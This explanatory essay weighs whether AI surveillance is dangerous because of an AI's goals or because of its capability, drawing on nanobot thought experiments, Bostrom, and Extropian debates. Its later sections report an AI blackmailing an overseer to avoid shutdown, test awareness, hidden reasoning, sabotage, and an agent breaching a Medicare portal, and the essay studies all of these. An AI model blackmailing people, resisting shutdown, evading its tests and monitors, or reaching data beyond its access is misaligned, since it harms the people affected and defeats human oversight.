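# Does the danger of AI surveillance lie in the AI's goals or in the technology?

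## What the question asks

AI surveillance is the use of artificial intelligence to watch people, or to search and interpret records about them. Governments and companies already do it with cameras, phones and databases. Most of the public argument is about particular products and laws, but a more general disagreement underlies it. People disagree about whether the danger comes from the aims of whatever runs the system or from the system itself.

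Suppose an AI has filled the world with nanobots, machines too small to see that can sense and perhaps act anywhere, including inside the body. The AI can hear every conversation and read every letter as it is written. Nobody can find the machines or switch them off. Is the danger that the AI might have bad goals, or that anything at all can see this much?

Changing the AI's goals and its equipment separately gives four variants of the case.

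- The equipped guardian has nanobots everywhere and wants what is good for people. It looks for tumours, house fires and kidnappings.
- The equipped tyrant has the same nanobots and wants obedience. It looks for dissent.
- The unequipped guardian has the good goals but no nanobots. It sees only the ordinary cameras and records that people let it see.
- The unequipped tyrant has the bad goals and the same ordinary cameras and records.

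Nobody has built such machines, though in *The Ethics of Nanotechnology* (2002) Chen was already warning of molecule-sized microphones, cameras and homing beacons. The closest existing devices can do much less. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) describes swimming robots that measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, smaller than a grain of salt, and cost a penny each. They run on 75 nanowatts from solar panels and sense only temperature. A robot reports a reading by wiggling in a pattern that researchers decode through a microscope, so it would be poorly suited to spying. Flying robots are more advanced in some ways but much larger. Zewe (2026), in *This featherweight, flying robot carries its own sensors and computers*, reported on a flapping-wing robot from MIT that carries 244 milligrams of electronics and steers itself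 but still needs an external power source.

Making invisible sensors in the numbers the thought experiment needs would probably require atomically precise manufacturing, which means assembling materials with each atom in a chosen place. Laboratories can do a little of this. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), from the Ottawa company CBN Nano Technologies, demonstrates adding carbon atoms to, and removing silicon atoms from, chosen positions on a silicon surface. But complete control over both placement and bonding "remains a central challenge", according to *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026).

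*Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) considers, sector by sector, whether atomically precise manufacturing would be good or bad for society overall, while granting that it may never prove feasible. Umbrello and Baum could not determine whether its effect on surveillance would be good or bad. Cheap sensors that are hard to detect would help an oppressive regime find and crush dissent, and in the worst case would help an oppressive global government stay in power indefinitely. The same sensors could expose terrorists or reckless weapons programmes early enough to stop them, and could let citizens watch the police and the state, a practice called sousveillance. Umbrello and Baum concluded that the balance depends on details of governance nobody can yet know, and on contested value judgements about privacy, freedom and security.

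That finding gives some support to people who blame goals, since the same devices lead to opposite outcomes depending on who uses them. The support is limited because Umbrello and Baum were asking about a world with many governments, laws and citizens, where both good and bad actors would have the sensors. In the nanobot case, a single actor controls them all.

### The two theses

The goals thesis is the view that the danger of AI surveillance depends on what the controlling AI is trying to achieve. The capability thesis is the view that surveillance devices and data access are dangerous whatever their controller intends.

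The goals thesis and the capability thesis can both be supported by correct observations. Defenders of the goals thesis can compare the equipped guardian with the equipped tyrant, who have identical machines but offer very different prospects to the people under them. Defenders of the capability thesis can compare the two guardians, whose goals are identical, and note that people living with the equipped one still seem to have something to fear, or to object to, that the others lack. The two theses conflict only if the goals thesis takes its strong form, which holds that only goals matter and that a guardian with nanobots is no worse than one without them. The equipped guardian is therefore the hard case, as hardly anyone needs persuading that the tyrants are dangerous.

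"Intent" may refer to the AI's own goals (whatever the system in fact steers towards), to the purposes of its operator (the person or body that gives it instructions), or to the purposes of whoever controls the system later, after a theft, a sale or an election. The distinction matters because an AI's goals can be harmful whether or not they match its operator's purposes. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) describes two ways for the goals of a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, to turn out badly. A well-meaning team might make a design mistake and produce a machine devoted to manufacturing paperclips, or the creators might deliberately build a machine that serves only themselves. In the first case, the AI's goals differ from its operator's purposes. In the second, they match, so alignment, which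 means making an AI's goals match what somebody wants, has succeeded for the operator but failed for everyone else.

The purpose of surveillance can also change over time. Umbrello and Baum describe a scenario in which a government manufactures millions of tiny surveillance devices for foreign intelligence and later turns them on its own population in the name of homeland security. The devices themselves don't have to change. The goals thesis, as worded above, covers only the AI's own goals, so a defender would have to broaden it to include those of operators and their successors. In its broadest form, it becomes the claim that surveillance is safe as long as nobody who ever controls it means harm. That may well be true, but the condition is hard to meet.

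"Capability" also needs to be broken down, since a surveillance system can have up to four layers of it: sensing, stored data, analysis, and the power to act on people. Penn Engineering's robots have a little sensing and almost nothing else. Modern AI has mostly changed the analysis layer. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that AI systems can answer nuanced, open-ended questions about citizens, which conventional databases and keyword searches could not do. Old records become more revealing when a machine can read all of them, even if no one installs a new camera. Stored data also outlasts the sensing that produced it, so switching off a camera does not delete the footage it has already recorded.

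People who picture an all-seeing AI that only watches forget another layer, the power to act. At the extreme, Bostrom lists "fine-grained control of human mood, emotion, and motivation" among the applications of molecular manufacturing, and nanobots inside the body would be an obvious means to it. But an AI that only watches can still do harm, because it can inform a police force that has plenty of power to act.

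### Risk and wrong

A risk depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. People can complain of a wrong even if no harm follows. Suppose a landlord hides a camera in a tenant's bedroom, never watches the recordings, and dies without telling anyone. The tenant has suffered no identifiable loss, but most people would still say that the landlord wronged the tenant.

The goals thesis can be right about the risk of harm without being right about whether surveillance wrongs people. If the equipped guardian's goals are reliably good, the risk it poses may be tiny, which fits the goals thesis. Its subjects might still complain that they have lost their privacy, or that they live under a power they cannot check. Some philosophers call the latter domination and count it as a loss of freedom, however kindly that power is used. Whether these complaints are sound is open to argument, but evidence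 of good outcomes would not settle the matter. Umbrello and Baum describe their framework as "essentially consequentialist" and say it need not be the only correct one. Their verdict of ambiguity concerns benefits and harms, and leaves open whether filling the world with hidden sensors would in itself wrong people.

### A model of expected harm

For the risk half of the question a simple model is enough. List everyone who might end up in control of the system. For each of them, multiply the chance that they have control by the chance that they would misuse it, then multiply by the harm the capability allows, and add up the results:

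expected harm = Σ (chance that controller *i* has control × chance that *i* misuses the system × harm the capability allows)

"Misuse" has to include honest blunders here, or a well-meaning and incompetent AI would count as safe. The units of harm are arbitrary.

We first consider each controller separately, as if we knew which one was in charge. We assume that the nanobots allow 100 units of harm and that ordinary cameras and records allow 5. We also assume that a guardian has a 1% chance of misusing whatever it has, and a tyrant a 50% chance.

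| Variant | Harm the capability allows | Chance of misuse | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unequipped guardian | 5 | 1% | 0.05 |
| Equipped guardian | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Unequipped tyrant | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Equipped tyrant | 100 | 50% | 50 |

These numbers give both sides some support. The equipped guardian is less dangerous than the unequipped tyrant despite having twenty times the capability, which fits the goals thesis. But the equipped guardian is also twenty times as dangerous as the unequipped one, though their goals are the same. The figures are invented, and the ranking of the middle two rows depends on them. If the guardian's chance of misuse were 3% instead of 1%, the equipped guardian would be more dangerous than the unequipped tyrant. Whatever the figures, halving the chance of misuse reduces the danger exactly as much as halving the harm the system allows, because the two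 are multiplied.

The sum over controllers matters when it is uncertain who will have control. Suppose the guardian has a 90% chance of keeping the nanobots and would cause 1 unit of harm with them, while a tyrant has a 10% chance of taking them and would cause 50. Expected harm is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50, or 5.9 units. The tyrant accounts for 5 of those units, even though he will probably never be in control. Making the guardian more virtuous could remove at most the other 0.9.

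The multiplication comes from the study of military threats. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer published the formula Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent. *Rethinking Threat* (Vandepeer, 2011) shows that American and British intelligence agencies were already thinking in a similar way before then. It also quotes a later version by Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence: "if either one is zero, the threat is zero". By that rule a perfectly reliable guardian would pose no threat however many nanobots it had. So the strong goals thesis is right about risk in this limiting case, provided the guardian never makes a harmful mistake and no one else can ever get hold of the machines.

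Greenhough recounts in *The origin of threat assessment* that Singer used the formula in writing about disarmament, and proposed that states hand their weapons to the United Nations instead of dismantling them. In terms of the model above, this would change who has control but not the harm the capability allows. According to Greenhough, the fall of the Soviet Union reduced the Cold War threat by removing the intent rather than the capability.

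Singer's formula multiplies estimated capability by estimated intent, so it describes how threatening one state looks to another, not how dangerous it is. Vandepeer's main complaint is that agencies took the formula from clearly defined states and applied it to shadowy groups, for which it is too simple. It is even harder to apply to the nanobot case. Cold War analysts could at least try to count missiles, but people living among invisible sensors would have trouble estimating either capability or intent. They might feel safe under the equipped tyrant until it acted.

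### Why the factors do not stay apart

In the table, goals and equipment vary independently. In practice, changing one may change the other, and much of the dispute comes from this.

An AI's goals can lead it to acquire new capabilities. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop molecular manufacturing itself, along with nearly every other technology people can foresee, and concluded that the choice of its initial motivations is of the utmost importance. On this view, an unequipped tyrant that is able enough builds the technology it wants, and its expected harm rises from 2.5 to 50 without anyone equipping it. The guardian may also expand its surveillance, since an AI that wants to catch every tumour and every kidnapping has a strong reason to see everything.

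At least one AI system already does, on a small scale, the kind of work that Bostrom's argument requires of an AI. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States have an AI system that moves individual molecules to build materials to order. *Cette IA construit un matériau, molécule par molécule* (Adrien, 2026) reports that the system spent more than 25 hours on one structure. Human scientists set the task, and it is a very long way from filling the world with sensors.

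Capability may also attract or alter intent. Commenting on the AI company Anthropic's refusal to permit mass profiling of citizens with its models, SiliconANGLE argued that AI makes sweeping surveillance "both technically possible and operationally attractive". This is a commentator's judgement, but the mechanism is familiar. An official who could never have searched everyone's messages had no reason to consider doing it. Once the search takes an afternoon, somebody will propose it. A powerful system is also more worth stealing, which raises the chance that someone with bad intentions will control it.

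Even a modest effect of this sort can greatly increase expected harm. If nanobots raise the guardian's chance of misuse from 1% to 10%, because they create new temptations or because more people now pressure its operator, expected harm rises from 0.05 to 10, a two-hundredfold increase from a twentyfold growth in capability.

International relations scholars have studied both factors for decades. *Mathematical modeling of the effects of "capability" and "intent" on the stability* describes a long tradition of models in which military capability changes over time, and newer models in which intent also shifts between good will and malice. In a related idea, the security dilemma, even two states with purely defensive aims may arm against each other because neither can be sure of the other's intentions. Two guardians built by rival governments could do the same, each adding sensors because the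 other has them.

Each side can therefore claim to have found the underlying cause. If an AI's goals lead it to acquire surveillance capability, controlling devices without addressing those goals only delays the danger. If having the capability leads people and machines to form the intent to use it, good motives at the start are a poor guarantee of safety, because what matters is the motives they will have once the system is running.

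## The argument that the AI's goals decide the danger

The argument that the AI's goals decide the danger developed among writers who expected AI and nanotechnology to arrive close together. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), which introduced nanotechnology to general readers, K. Eric Drexler warned that thinking machines and replicators (machines that build copies of themselves) could each threaten life on Earth. He feared both accidents and what governments might do with these machines.

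Drexler listed AI and nanotechnology as two dangers. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2001), then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, proposed using AI to deal with the danger from nanotechnology. He argued that AI differs from nanotechnology, biotechnology and nuclear technology because people can give it a conscience. An AI that understood its own purpose could object to what its owner did with it, whereas a toaster can't because it doesn't know that it is a toaster. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that worked for the advertising company DoubleClick and refused to target anybody with cigarette adverts.

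In the 2003 paper on superintelligence, Bostrom likewise gave priority to the choice of the AI's top goal. Both writers recommended working on friendly superintelligence before nanotechnology, because it could then help with the dangers of nanotechnology. In the reverse order, they argued, humanity would have to survive nanotechnology and then superintelligence as well.

### The Sysop Scenario

"Sysop" is short for system operator, the person who administers a shared computer. In Yudkowsky's scenario, a friendly superintelligence becomes the operating system for all the matter in the solar system. It sweeps the Earth with nanobots, or whatever smaller machines prove possible. It then lets everyone alive choose between staying on Earth and moving their mind onto a computer, with a six-billionth share of the solar system to live on.

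The Sysop would do nearly anything people asked, including making them superintelligent. It would refuse to kill someone else for you, give you more than your share of resources, or upgrade a person who didn't want it. You could do as you liked with your own matter, but if you tried to turn it into a laser pointed at a neighbour's house, you would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounds like a child's fantasy, but offered it to show that an all-powerful AI need not be meddlesome.

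Yudkowsky had two reasons for expecting a friendly AI to take on such a role. First, he argued that a world of many independent superintelligences would sooner or later include an aggressor. If each new AI had an independent 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one among a hundred would be 63%. Second, he argued that impregnable defences would not help, because the ruler of a sealed-off community could torture its inhabitants and no outsider could get in to stop it. He called such a place a "hell polis".

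The section on the Sysop never mentions privacy. Yudkowsky expected the Sysop to remain present even on an Earth populated by people who had turned down the new technology, "utterly unobtrusive, one hopes, but still there". Its job would include stopping anyone from using a home computer to create an AI capable of suffering in order to torment it. The Sysop could hardly do this without knowing what every home computer was running. It is therefore a guardian equipped for surveillance, though Yudkowsky wrote hardly anything about what it would see and concentrated on the harms it would prevent. The document comes closest to a privacy rule in its list of questions and answers, which describes a friendly AI as one that causes no involuntary "violation of personal space".

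He was more direct that December on the mailing list of the Extropians, a movement that hoped to use technology to overcome human limits. In a thread called "The Politics of Dancing", Yudkowsky (2001) argued that if a superintelligence has no wish to boss people around, its motives can protect them as solidly as if it were physically unable to interfere. It would not care about people's sex lives, he argued, so their midnight trysts might as well take place beyond the reach of light from the solar system.

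This may be the purest statement of the goals thesis about privacy, but its scope is narrow. In the same post, Yudkowsky wrote that people are right to fear other minds when those minds are human, and that if the Sysop were a human mind, the proposal would be partly nonsense and otherwise "actively dangerous". *Creating Friendly AI* similarly argues for letting a friendly AI gather power as fast as it can, but that argument holds only if power corrupts humans alone. So the original argument gives no reason to worry less about surveillance by a police force or a company. It also compares a motive with a law of physics, even though an AI, unlike a law of physics, can be retrained or stolen.

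Yudkowsky had a standing challenge for critics, quoted on the list by Fehlinger (2001) in March of that year, to name one concrete thing that people should be able to do but that a Sysop would forbid. Intangible qualities, such as having nanobots fully under one's own control, did not count. This excluded the objection of Worley (2001), who disliked the idea of his own nanobots having to go through the Sysop at all. Keeping a secret from the Sysop is an obvious candidate, but it is unclear whether that is a concrete act or an intangible quality, and much of the privacy question depends on the answer.

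### The premises

Defenders of the goals thesis can put their case in three premises.

1. The controller settles what a device does with its data. A microphone has no plans of its own.
2. The same nanobots would protect people under a controller with good goals and harm them under one with bad goals.
3. An AI able to build nanobots could reach bad ends by other means, so forbidding nanobots removes little of the danger.

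According to this argument, the danger of AI surveillance depends on the AI's goals. Two more general ideas about AI support this view, both of which Bostrom (2012) set out in *The Superintelligent Will*.

The orthogonality thesis holds that roughly any level of intelligence could go with roughly any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can apply to counting the grains of sand on a beach as well as to curing disease. There are small exceptions, since a very simple system may not have room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. The thesis also doesn't imply that giving an AI a chosen goal would be easy.

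If the orthogonality thesis is right, nobody can infer from an AI's ability to build nanobots whether it will use them kindly or cruelly. They would have to find out what the AI is trying to do, which fits the goals thesis well.

Bostrom's other idea, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate aims serve almost any final goal. An agent will usually do better if it survives, keeps its present goals, thinks more clearly, and has better technology and more resources. It will also tend to seek information. In decision theory, the value of a piece of information is how much having it improves the expected result of the best decisions.

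Suppose an AI's only goal is to count sand. It estimates a 10% chance that people are planning to switch it off, in which case it would lose 100 units of whatever it values. It can protect itself completely by giving up 20 units. If it knows nothing more, its best choice is to do nothing and accept an expected loss of 10. If it can listen to everyone's conversations, it gives up the 20 units only when there is a plan, so its expected loss is 10% of 20, or 2. Eavesdropping is therefore worth 8 units to the AI, even though it has no interest in people.

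So an AI could want the same things as a tyrant without being one. Bostrom added several qualifications. Information is worthless to an agent if it will never change a decision, and gathering it takes time and effort. An agent with weak technology or strong rivals may not find expansion worthwhile. An AI without rivals might also avoid a technology because one of its final values rules it out, or because it isn't sure it will remain stable and doesn't want to make a later collapse worse.

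Instrumental convergence supports the goals thesis less clearly than orthogonality does. It explains why an AI with careless goals would build a surveillance system, which makes the goals look like the source of the danger. But if nearly every goal gives a reason to watch people, then very different AIs will end up with similar equipment, and few goals would make that equipment safe. An AI with a fixed goal can also behave differently when its situation changes. In Bostrom's example, an AI that wants only to calculate digits of pi may behave well as long as cooperation yields the most digits, then attack humanity once it expects destroying humanity to yield more. A new capability is one of the things that could change its situation in this way.

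### Does the controller settle what happens?

Some harms occur without the equipped guardian intending them. Suppose it stores the conversations it hears to learn to recognise kidnappings, and a flaw in the storage lets a blackmailer copy a year of one family's conversations. In another house, the guardian mistakes a play rehearsal for a murder plot and sends the police, who break down the door.

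A defender of the goals thesis can fairly reply that anyone who copies the data, as the blackmailer does, controls it from then on, and that the harm comes from that person's goals. This reply relies on the broad version of the thesis, which covers everyone who ever gets control, but it still locates the danger in goals.

The police raid is a harder case for this argument. The best reply is probably that a controller with really good goals would know that it makes mistakes, so it would check before calling the police and delete recordings it no longer needed. Yudkowsky wanted a friendly AI to recognize its own fallibility in this way. This is a convincing description of a good controller, but the caution works by reducing what the system stores and does. Anyone who says the controller should delete recordings because they are dangerous accepts the capability thesis, at least about recordings.

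### The comparison runs both ways

The most persuasive part of the argument is the contrast between guardian and tyrant, in which only the goals change and expected harm rises from 1 unit to 50. But taking away the tyrant's nanobots while keeping its bad goals cuts expected harm from 50 units to 2.5, so by the same reasoning the hardware is decisive too. The high expected harm depends on both the bad goals and the nanobots. The contrast between guardian and tyrant therefore shows that goals matter, but gives no reason to think that hardware doesn't.

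The defender can reply that without the nanobots, a guardian could no longer find tumours early or stop kidnappings, whereas correcting a tyrant's goals removes the harm and keeps those benefits. On this view, capability makes an outcome larger, while goals decide whether it is good or bad, so goals are the better thing to fix. That seems right if someone can fix them, but a reason to prefer one remedy doesn't show that the technology plays no part in the danger.

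Yudkowsky's card-turning argument is a better reply. Removing the nanobots removes the harm only if nobody else will have them. If other people or other AIs can build such machines, a guardian without them leaves everyone exposed to the first aggressor, so we should compare a world with a well-equipped guardian to a world with many equipped strangers. This answers the objection directly, but only if we also assume that the technology will spread unless a guardian prevents it and that attack beats defence. On the second assumption, Yudkowsky himself wrote that "It could go either way". The reply can also hardly show that capability is harmless, because it justifies having a guardian by the danger of capability in the wrong hands.

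### Would forbidding nanobots remove much?

The third premise is the substitution argument. Yudkowsky wrote that an intelligence well beyond human level would be an enormous power "with or without the trappings of material technology". It would probably find the material technology soon enough. In 2001 he thought that an AI able to work out how proteins fold could develop nanotechnology in the time laboratories take to synthesise some DNA and make protein from it. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom goes further and suggests that a superintelligence on an isolated computer, able only to exchange text with its handlers, might persuade them to let it out.

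The benefit of forbidding nanobots depends on how easily the AI could find another way to do the same harm. Suppose the tyrant without nanobots has some chance of causing the full 100 units of harm by other means, and otherwise can cause only 5. As before, there is a 50% chance that it misuses whatever it has.

| Chance of finding another route | Expected harm without nanobots | Reduction from 50 units |
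|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45.25 | 9.5% |
| 10% | 7.25 | 85.5% |

The top row describes a vastly capable AI, for which the premise holds. The bottom row is closer to a limited AI, such as a police department's AI assistant that has bad goals but no password for the telephone records. It might guess the password or persuade an officer to share it, since access controls sometimes fail. But often it will fail to get in, and then the lack of access protects people.

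Going from intelligence to hardware has also been slower than the protein example suggested. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved the problem of predicting protein shapes in 2020, but nobody has built nanobots yet. This suggests that laboratory work can cause delays even after the intellectual problem is solved. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky, because he had a general superintelligence in mind and AlphaFold is a narrow tool.

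Defenders can answer that limited AIs don't stay limited, and that we will learn little about the systems we should worry about from controls that work today. *Creating Friendly AI* describes a control with a short useful life. Yudkowsky recommended that any self-improving AI have a counter for improvements made without a programmer's approval. If an ordinary day brings 1,000 improvements, the AI should stop seeking more once 50,000 unapproved ones have built up, and shut down at 51,000. He called this a makeshift. An AI clever enough to notice the counter might not obey it unless its own goals gave it a reason to. The defenders' answer is a good one about the long run, but Yudkowsky, the leading advocate of getting the goals right, also recommended a limit on capability in the meantime.

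Substitution ought to help the guardian as well. If a superintelligence can achieve bad ends without nanobots, it can presumably achieve good ones without them, and then forbidding them sacrifices little. A defender might plausibly reply that protection is harder, because seizing power may take one breakthrough, while preventing every kidnapping means watching every place where one could happen. But a tyrant who wants to punish every whispered complaint needs the same coverage. The substitution argument is therefore weakest on the harm peculiar to surveillance, since other means may work just as well for killing people or taking over a government but will not let anyone listen in every bedroom.

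### Sysops and enlightened despots

The Extropians argued over much of this on 3 August 2001. Brian Atkins of the Singularity Institute had defended the Sysop as "volition-based", meaning that everyone could live as they chose without being able to trample on others. He thought the only other stable outcome was everyone's death, and he invited people to name another.

Anders Sandberg replied on the list under the heading "Sysops and enlightened despots". Sandberg (2001) granted, for the sake of argument, that the AI means well, but argued that even an enlightened despot fails because good government requires accurate information about what everybody wants, which no human ruler can have. An all-knowing AI would have to handle roughly as much information as the whole of society processes. This would make it a sizeable part of that society, and it would itself produce a great deal that needed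 watching. Whenever anything else became more complex, the AI would have to grow to keep ahead. Sandberg concluded that either growth has to stop or society ends up inside an ever larger system that spends most of its resources monitoring itself.

Sandberg (1999) pointed out in a post that a ruler as complex as its society would be as hard to regulate as the society itself. He added that playing the computer game Civilization II had taught him how frightening an enlightened despot can be, because he had once considered cheering up a city by sending its musketeers to certain death elsewhere.

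Brian Atkins (2001) answered Sandberg the same day. He argued that the Sysop needs to be only as intelligent as the most complex single being it protects. It has to study anything new, but afterwards it has a "recipe" and can handle the next case with few resources. It can also send copies of itself wherever society expands. Atkins expected the cost to be fairly steady, like that of electricity or government.

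A sum helps to show where they differ. Suppose that monitoring one unit of computation takes *f* units of further computation, and that the monitoring has to be monitored too. For a society that does *N* units, the total cost of monitoring is

*N* × (*f* + *f*² + *f*³ + …) = *N* × *f* / (1 − *f*), provided *f* is less than 1.

If *f* is 0.1, monitoring adds about 11% to what society already does, which is Atkins's steady overhead. If *f* is 0.5, monitoring doubles the total. As *f* approaches 1, the total grows without limit, which is the outcome Sandberg feared. Atkins's recipes are a reason to think that *f* is small, while Sandberg's claim that the watcher must match the society puts it near 1. Neither offered a figure. The following May, Leitl (2002) still insisted that even short-term decisions would require detailed models of a great many agents, and Yudkowsky was still asking to see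 the numbers.

Sandberg also objected that no finite amount of computing can settle whether some things are dangerous. Atkins replied that the Sysop could simulate anything smaller than itself and see what it does. This doesn't quite answer the objection, because a program may later do something it didn't do during the simulation. The Sysop could forbid anything it cannot verify, but Sandberg had already objected that this would confine human development to a small safe region.

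Sandberg's argument matters for the goals thesis because it holds even if the AI is perfectly benevolent. A benevolent guardian still has to find out what is happening, so it needs ever more capability and has to monitor more of everyone's life. More information could then leak if anything went wrong, and a successor could take over a more capable system that holds more information.

Fehlinger had warned in March that a Sysop would have to keep improving itself, perhaps forever, to out-think every possible conspiracy among its clients, and that it might change in some unforeseen way. Yudkowsky (2001) replied within hours that a friendly superintelligence would give up the role if the role stopped serving people, since being a Sysop is only a means to its goals. This reply works only if the goals themselves haven't drifted, because the AI's judgement about when to step down would drift with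 them.

Other members of the list objected even to a Sysop that worked. A poster signing as Reason (2001) argued that people might use their freedom to dismantle the Sysop, and that it could stop them only by force, so the society would not be free. Robert Bradbury, quoted by Samantha Atkins (2001), feared amoral AI more than nanotechnology, which is close to the goals thesis, but he didn't want to live in a world run by any Sysop "no matter how friendly". The philosopher Robert Sparrow has since developed a similar objection to friendly AI.

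## Whether an AI's goals can be relied on

The last few objections assume that the AI is friendly. In practice, someone would have to make it friendly and then check whether they had succeeded. People under surveillance can take little comfort from the goals thesis unless both are possible. There is now some evidence on whether they are, from tests that gave AI models access to mailboxes and from cases where models broke into real databases that nobody meant them to enter.

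### Blackmail from a mailbox

In 2025 Anthropic published a case study of what it called agentic misalignment. The study tested AI models from several companies as agents, able to take actions with software tools as well as answer questions, and some chose to do serious harm in fictional dilemmas. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) returned to these tests in *Teaching Claude Why* to find out what had gone wrong with Claude, Anthropic's own model, and how to correct it.

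In the blackmail test, an AI works for a fictional company and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads and answers emails, and has no access to any other technical system. It learns from the emails that a man called Kyle is about to wipe it, with the chief executive's approval, and that Kyle is having an affair. The AI can accept the wipe, argue against it, or threaten to expose the affair.

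Models that chose blackmail often reasoned much as Bostrom's account of instrumental convergence predicts. One wrote that it needed to prevent its decommissioning because that would end its ability to serve American interests. It noted that the threat could count as blackmail, but called this an "ethical gray area".

Anthropic's post *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail up to 96% of the time in one test. Two other tests gave the AI a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across all three tests.

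The rate also depended on morally irrelevant details. In one sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in science fiction tend to. The name Claude brought back some of the character the model had learned in safety training.

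These tests deliberately combine a strong goal with an unethical way to reach it, so the 96% figure doesn't estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail someone. But they do show that the harm required both a motive and access to the emails. Without the emails, an AI trying to avoid being wiped would have had nothing to threaten Kyle with. An AI with no objection to the wipe could have read about the affair without using it against him.

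Defenders of the capability thesis can add that the company never set out to spy on Kyle. It wanted its emails answered, and an assistant that reads all the emails will come across the affair. Rules about access would not have helped either, because the AI had permission to read everything it read and did nothing improper until it used the information.

### Changing the AI and leaving the mailbox

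Kutasov and colleagues then kept the tests the same and changed the AI. They first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced similar traps and did nothing wrong, but this helped surprisingly little. Examples in which the AI also explained its values worked much better. Amounts of text below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
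|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar traps | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI behaves well and explains its values | 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| An AI advises people on their own dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The examples in the last row are the most interesting because they look nothing like the test. They are ordinary chats in which a person could achieve something reasonable by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, a 20,000-word document that describes the model's values and character and plays a direct part in its training (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, *Claude's Constitution, with Amanda Askell*, 2026). When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting step, the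 rate went back up to 19%.

In a separate experiment, a model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% after it was trained on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail.

After the advice training, a model in Kyle's scenario worked through five options. It rejected blackmail as a violation of his privacy. It decided against telling the company's leaders about the affair because this was gossip unrelated to the technical decision. In the end it accepted the wipe.

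This experiment comes close to testing the comparison between the equipped guardian and the equipped tyrant. With the mailbox and the secret unchanged, training removed nearly all the measured harm. Taking away the mailbox would also have prevented the blackmail, but the AI could not then have answered the emails. On this evidence, the goals thesis is right that motives can make an enormous difference and that working on them can be the better remedy.

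The same research also complicates the view that the danger lies in the AI's goals. Kutasov and colleagues traced the original failures mainly to a gap in safety training, which had consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tools. That training was enough for chatbots but not for models that could act. Giving the models tools exposed behaviour that their conduct in chats gave little reason to expect. It would be similarly hard to predict what an AI would do with nanobots from watching it behave well with ordinary cameras.

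### What a perfect score proves

According to Anthropic, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. How reassuring this is depends partly on how the models achieved it. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, for example, on scenarios similar to the test. It hardly ever blackmailed anyone afterwards, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it can stop a problem from showing up in the test without removing much of it.

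A model may also notice that it is being tested. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a researcher recalled that Sonnet 4.5 had scored an apparently perfect 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, but it turned out that the model could tell when it was being tested. This problem would be much worse with a guardian AI equipped to hear every conversation, because it could hear its inspectors planning their tests. Expanding such an AI's surveillance would therefore make it harder to find out what its goals are.

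One alternative is to read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, warns that this is becoming less dependable because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it out. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. Lindsey's team at Anthropic is therefore working on ways to inspect a model's internal activity directly.

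Lindsey also wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the results from seven months earlier, when Kutasov and colleagues found that some methods carried over to new situations and others didn't. But Lindsey's more pessimistic assessment probably matters more for anyone deciding whether to trust an AI with surveillance, because Lindsey could consider both tests and real incidents, including attacks by AI systems on real people's computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

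Even if the tests were ideal, an AI that passed them all could still misuse private information. Suppose it does so with probability *p* each time a certain opportunity arises. The chance of seeing no misuse in *n* independent tests of this kind is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so a clean record rules out, with 95% confidence, only values of *p* above about 3/*n*. After 1,000 clean tests, *p* could still be 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 misuses in a million such opportunities.

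The real number is smaller, because most mailboxes contain nothing so tempting. But the calculation assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real life and that the AI can't tell the two apart, and both assumptions are doubtful.

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, evhub (2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned" but was very worried about future systems. evhub would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want after ideal reflection over what a typical human would want. Kutasov and colleagues also call the alignment of superintelligent AI an unsolved problem, and an AI able to fill the world with nanobots would presumably be superintelligent.

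### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent's task was to research medical spending. According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

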